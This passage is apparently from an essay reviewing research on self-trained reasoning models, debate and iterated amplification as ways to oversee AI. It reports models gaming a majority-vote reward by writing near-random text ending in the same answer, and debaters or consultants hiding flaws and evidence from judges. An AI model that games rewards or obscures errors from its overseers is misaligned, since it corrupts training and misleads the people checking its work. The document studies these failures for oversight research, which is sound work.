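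#### Collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same method but trained for longer. With two of the three training sets, the model's best scores on new questions matched those of a model trained on correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

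As accuracy fell, the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues pointed out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, since attempts that all end in the same answer all agree with the majority.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clear example, in which two responses both got full reward. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, the model worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0.

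A vote can also lock in a wrong answer to a single question. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, the wrong answer will usually win. Training then makes it more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching its most likely answer makes the probability of that answer approach 1, whether or not it is correct.

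Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training near the peak, which they found by testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers, equal to 1% of the training set. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the questions, which delayed the collapse. The third was to take all the labels from the original model and never update them. This kept training stable and worked about as well as using new votes, but the loop could no longer produce better labels than the ones it started with.

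He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with other rewards that a model generates for itself, including rewards for being confident. The team included *TTRL*'s first author. Better engineering did not prevent the collapse, and when it happened depended mainly on what the model knew at the start. They concluded that all these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when the model is most confident about its correct answers and does harm when it is confidently wrong. Training on a small set of questions avoided the collapse, even when the model's first choices were all wrong.

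#### Why many wrong labels can do little harm

In *TTRL*, the share of MATH-500 questions on which the majority was right rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. This is puzzling if voting only strengthens the answer a model already prefers, because that should never turn a wrong majority into a right one.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found an explanation in how training combines many questions. Each update uses a whole batch of questions to change one shared set of parameters. A question's own label typically accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions account for the rest. A wrong label therefore matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. A hundred errors in unrelated directions add up to about ten times the size of one error, compared with a hundred times if they all point the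 same way.

Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority answers with the update from correct answers, using the same responses. Across five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction once the researchers corrected for random variation between batches. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-answer update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

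They also deliberately corrupted correct labels. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the rewards did not change the direction of the update, but it was ruined when the same share was reversed by a single rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. Wilson and colleagues proved that if each reward has a probability ε of being reversed at random, the expected update shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. The careless judge in the counter game had the same effect on the value of three counters, while the judge who always got three counters wrong was following a single rule.

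The collapse fits this explanation as well. A model that always answers 0 is rewarded on every question, so its errors all push training in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when a model shares a widespread misconception or sees the same questions so often that labeling errors build up. Even in their own experiments, the model trained on correct answers did better than the one trained on majority labels. A month later, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reported that there was no formal framework for when such labels are reliable, and that this made better methods harder to design.

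The official who read the pension plan made the kind of error that officials share. If officials generally give high marks to plans that read smoothly, asking a hundred of them won't help, because their mistakes all favour the same sort of plan. Wilson and colleagues tested something similar, a reward model that had learned to prefer certain responses, and found that its updates were measurably worse than those from correct answers.

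### When checking is easier than producing

A better substitute would use a check that is more reliable than the answers it checks. For some problems, such a check is easy. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and its own check accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct, so training on them can improve the model. If the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, only 60% of the accepted answers are correct, the same as before the check, and training on them doesn't improve the model.

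*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much language models could gain by filtering their answers in this way. On a set of school-level mathematics problems, the more capable models in one family were not always better judges of their own work, even though the problems had exact answers. When the models judged each answer quickly, the relative gap was −1.6% for the smallest model, 7.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters, −6.1% for one with 14 billion, and 4.6% for the largest, with 72 billion. A negative gap means that filtering made the answers worse. When the models reasoned before scoring each answer, the gap was between roughly zero and 2.5%.

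A check is more useful when it doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking answers with outside tools can prevent this. He and colleagues also tested rewards that rely on problems being easier to check than to solve. Accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse, though they called this evidence preliminary.

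Go has an enormous gap of this kind, but the pension plan may have almost none, because finding the false assumption about saving takes much of the knowledge the official would need to write a sound plan.

### A judge's verdict as the result of the game

Debate is meant to make checking easier. Two AI systems argue, and the judge's verdict is the result of the game. The verdict can replace the win signal only if the honest side tends to win.

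Most experiments have compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. Judges are less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, according to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In experiments with human consultants, the consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by hiding the relevant evidence.

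*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this with language models in both roles. Debate beat consultancy, and there was some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. When the stronger model could choose which side to argue, a judge was less likely to reinforce its wrong answers in a debate than in a consultancy. But the researchers considered consultancy easy to beat. In tasks based on an article that only the debaters could read, debate neither clearly outperformed a judge who answered alone nor matched a judge who had read the article. Either result would have been better evidence for debate than beating consultancy.

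#### Arguments that hide their flaws

Debate also has a theoretical weakness. In the earlier prime number example, Bob could expose Alice's false count only because he could count the primes himself.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so Bob knows she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. If Bob picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right. She can then divide that range into ten smaller ones. Bob can't point to the flaw in her argument, and the judge has no reason to believe him.

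Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also affects iterated amplification, since a person may receive ten convincing answers to subquestions, one of them false, and have no way to find the false one. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up naturally in debate experiments.

#### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a human judge decides whether the claim reached is true.

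In a simplified version with one round, Alice's reward is the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and Bob's estimate, counted as positive if she correctly said whether his estimate was too high or too low, and negative if she didn't. Suppose exactly one of her ten claims is false and nobody knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. But if her argument is sound and she knows that all ten claims are true, she gains 0.1 every time. Alice is therefore rewarded for knowing that the claims are true, and no longer benefits from a flaw she can't find.

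Every round of the full game has a reward for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's earlier and later estimates, and the rewards grow from round to round. If Bob gives false estimates for a while and then switches to honest ones, an honest Alice gains more from catching the change than she lost before it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can secure a certain positive reward against any estimator, however powerful. To do this, she needs a way to divide the problem into parts that she can solve and an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on any of them. The second, soundness, is that for every prover there is an estimator who can keep her average reward low if she often gives wrong answers. The estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover, even if her arguments are obfuscated.

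The argument must be ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho), which means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. In a chain of ten steps that all have to hold, ρ is 10, so the same error rate gives a risk of up to 50%.

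If Alice can find only fragile arguments, she will lose even when her answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this outcome because the rules provide no way to distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. Mathematical proofs are often fragile, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit proofs for a computer to check and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

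The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that the original definition of stability had caused in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error.

#### What the guarantees assume

By the theorem, if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε, which is more than 95% when ε = 1%. But her method of dividing problems may be unstable, or produce parts she can't solve, on no more than a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about one question in 410,000.

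The number of claims in each round also has to be small. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

Training may also be hard because the proof constructs Bob through a series of corrections, each of which requires the true answers. Nobody could do this for a question whose answer is unknown. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but ordinary training would still have to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the question of whether language models can learn to play this way to later experiments.

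The theorem also treats the human judge's answers in the last round as correct, which puts this judge in the same position as the one in the counter game. If people consistently get a small question wrong, an honest prover will lose reward for answering it correctly, and training will teach the prover to give the answer people expect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they still want to solve, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in how they divide a claim.

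### Whether small human judgements are enough

The main defence of iterated amplification is that it doesn't need a win signal because a person takes part in the process, whereas a model that trains on its own votes gets no outside input. A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* suggested that the person's answers to the smallest questions might be enough to ground the whole process.

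The counter game shows why this could work. Anyone who knows who wins with one, two or three counters, and how each larger pile depends on the smaller ones, can work out that the player to move will lose with 3,000 counters without playing the game. In the same way, reliable answers to small questions and a reliable way of combining them could settle a question too large for anyone to judge directly.

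A comment on *capability amplification* explains that if someone could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one, they could start from a network with random settings and wouldn't need a person. Amplification could more plausibly work when it starts from human judgement about short questions. The commenter was fairly optimistic that a person thinking for a very long time could exceed current human performance.

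The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues support the defence in a limited setting. Their model did not settle on a consistent set of false answers, but it had reliable facts and an exact rule for combining answers, which a person rarely has.

The defence holds more generally only if every chain of questions ends in something a person can settle. Suppose an official asks the model whether a pension plan is sound, and the model has learned to answer by predicting whether officials will approve the plan. If the officials rely on the model, "yes" and "no" are both stable answers, because the officials' decision will match whichever one the model gives. A value of zero in every position confirms itself in the same way.

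People also have to be right about the small questions, or at least wrong in unrelated ways. Random slips by many people may largely cancel out in training, as they did for Wilson and colleagues, but a common misconception or a shared preference for fluent writing would not. Dividing a question into smaller ones can reduce such errors if the smaller ones are easier to judge. It can also remove the context that would have exposed an error, as happened to Ought's judges when they read short quotations from film reviews.

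Each round of amplification must also be able to repair the errors of the last distillation. AlexMennen did not think distillation had to be perfect, because copying probably makes AlphaGo Zero's network a little worse in every round and the search more than makes up for it. In Go, finished games help with these repairs. In iterated amplification, the person has to notice that an answer is wrong, or at least ask a question that would reveal it.

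Partial checks against real outcomes could help. A city can't build the tram thousands of times, but other cities have built trams and have records of how many people ride them. The developers could ask the model to forecast passenger numbers for those lines without seeing the records, then compare. If it regularly predicted 60,000 trips where there were 45,000, they would know not to trust its estimate for the new line. AlphaGo Zero's training included a similar check, in which the program played out a tenth of its games to test whether it was resigning too early. Such a check works only if the sample resembles the cases that matter. Past tram lines may be a poor guide to a city where most people have started using driverless taxis.

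We can't tell from ticket records how much an hour of a passenger's time is worth. The person's judgement of that value helps define what counts as a good result, so its role is closer to that of the rules of Go. Unlike those rules, it can change with further thought. A city council that settles on £4 an hour might choose £7 after hearing from the passengers.
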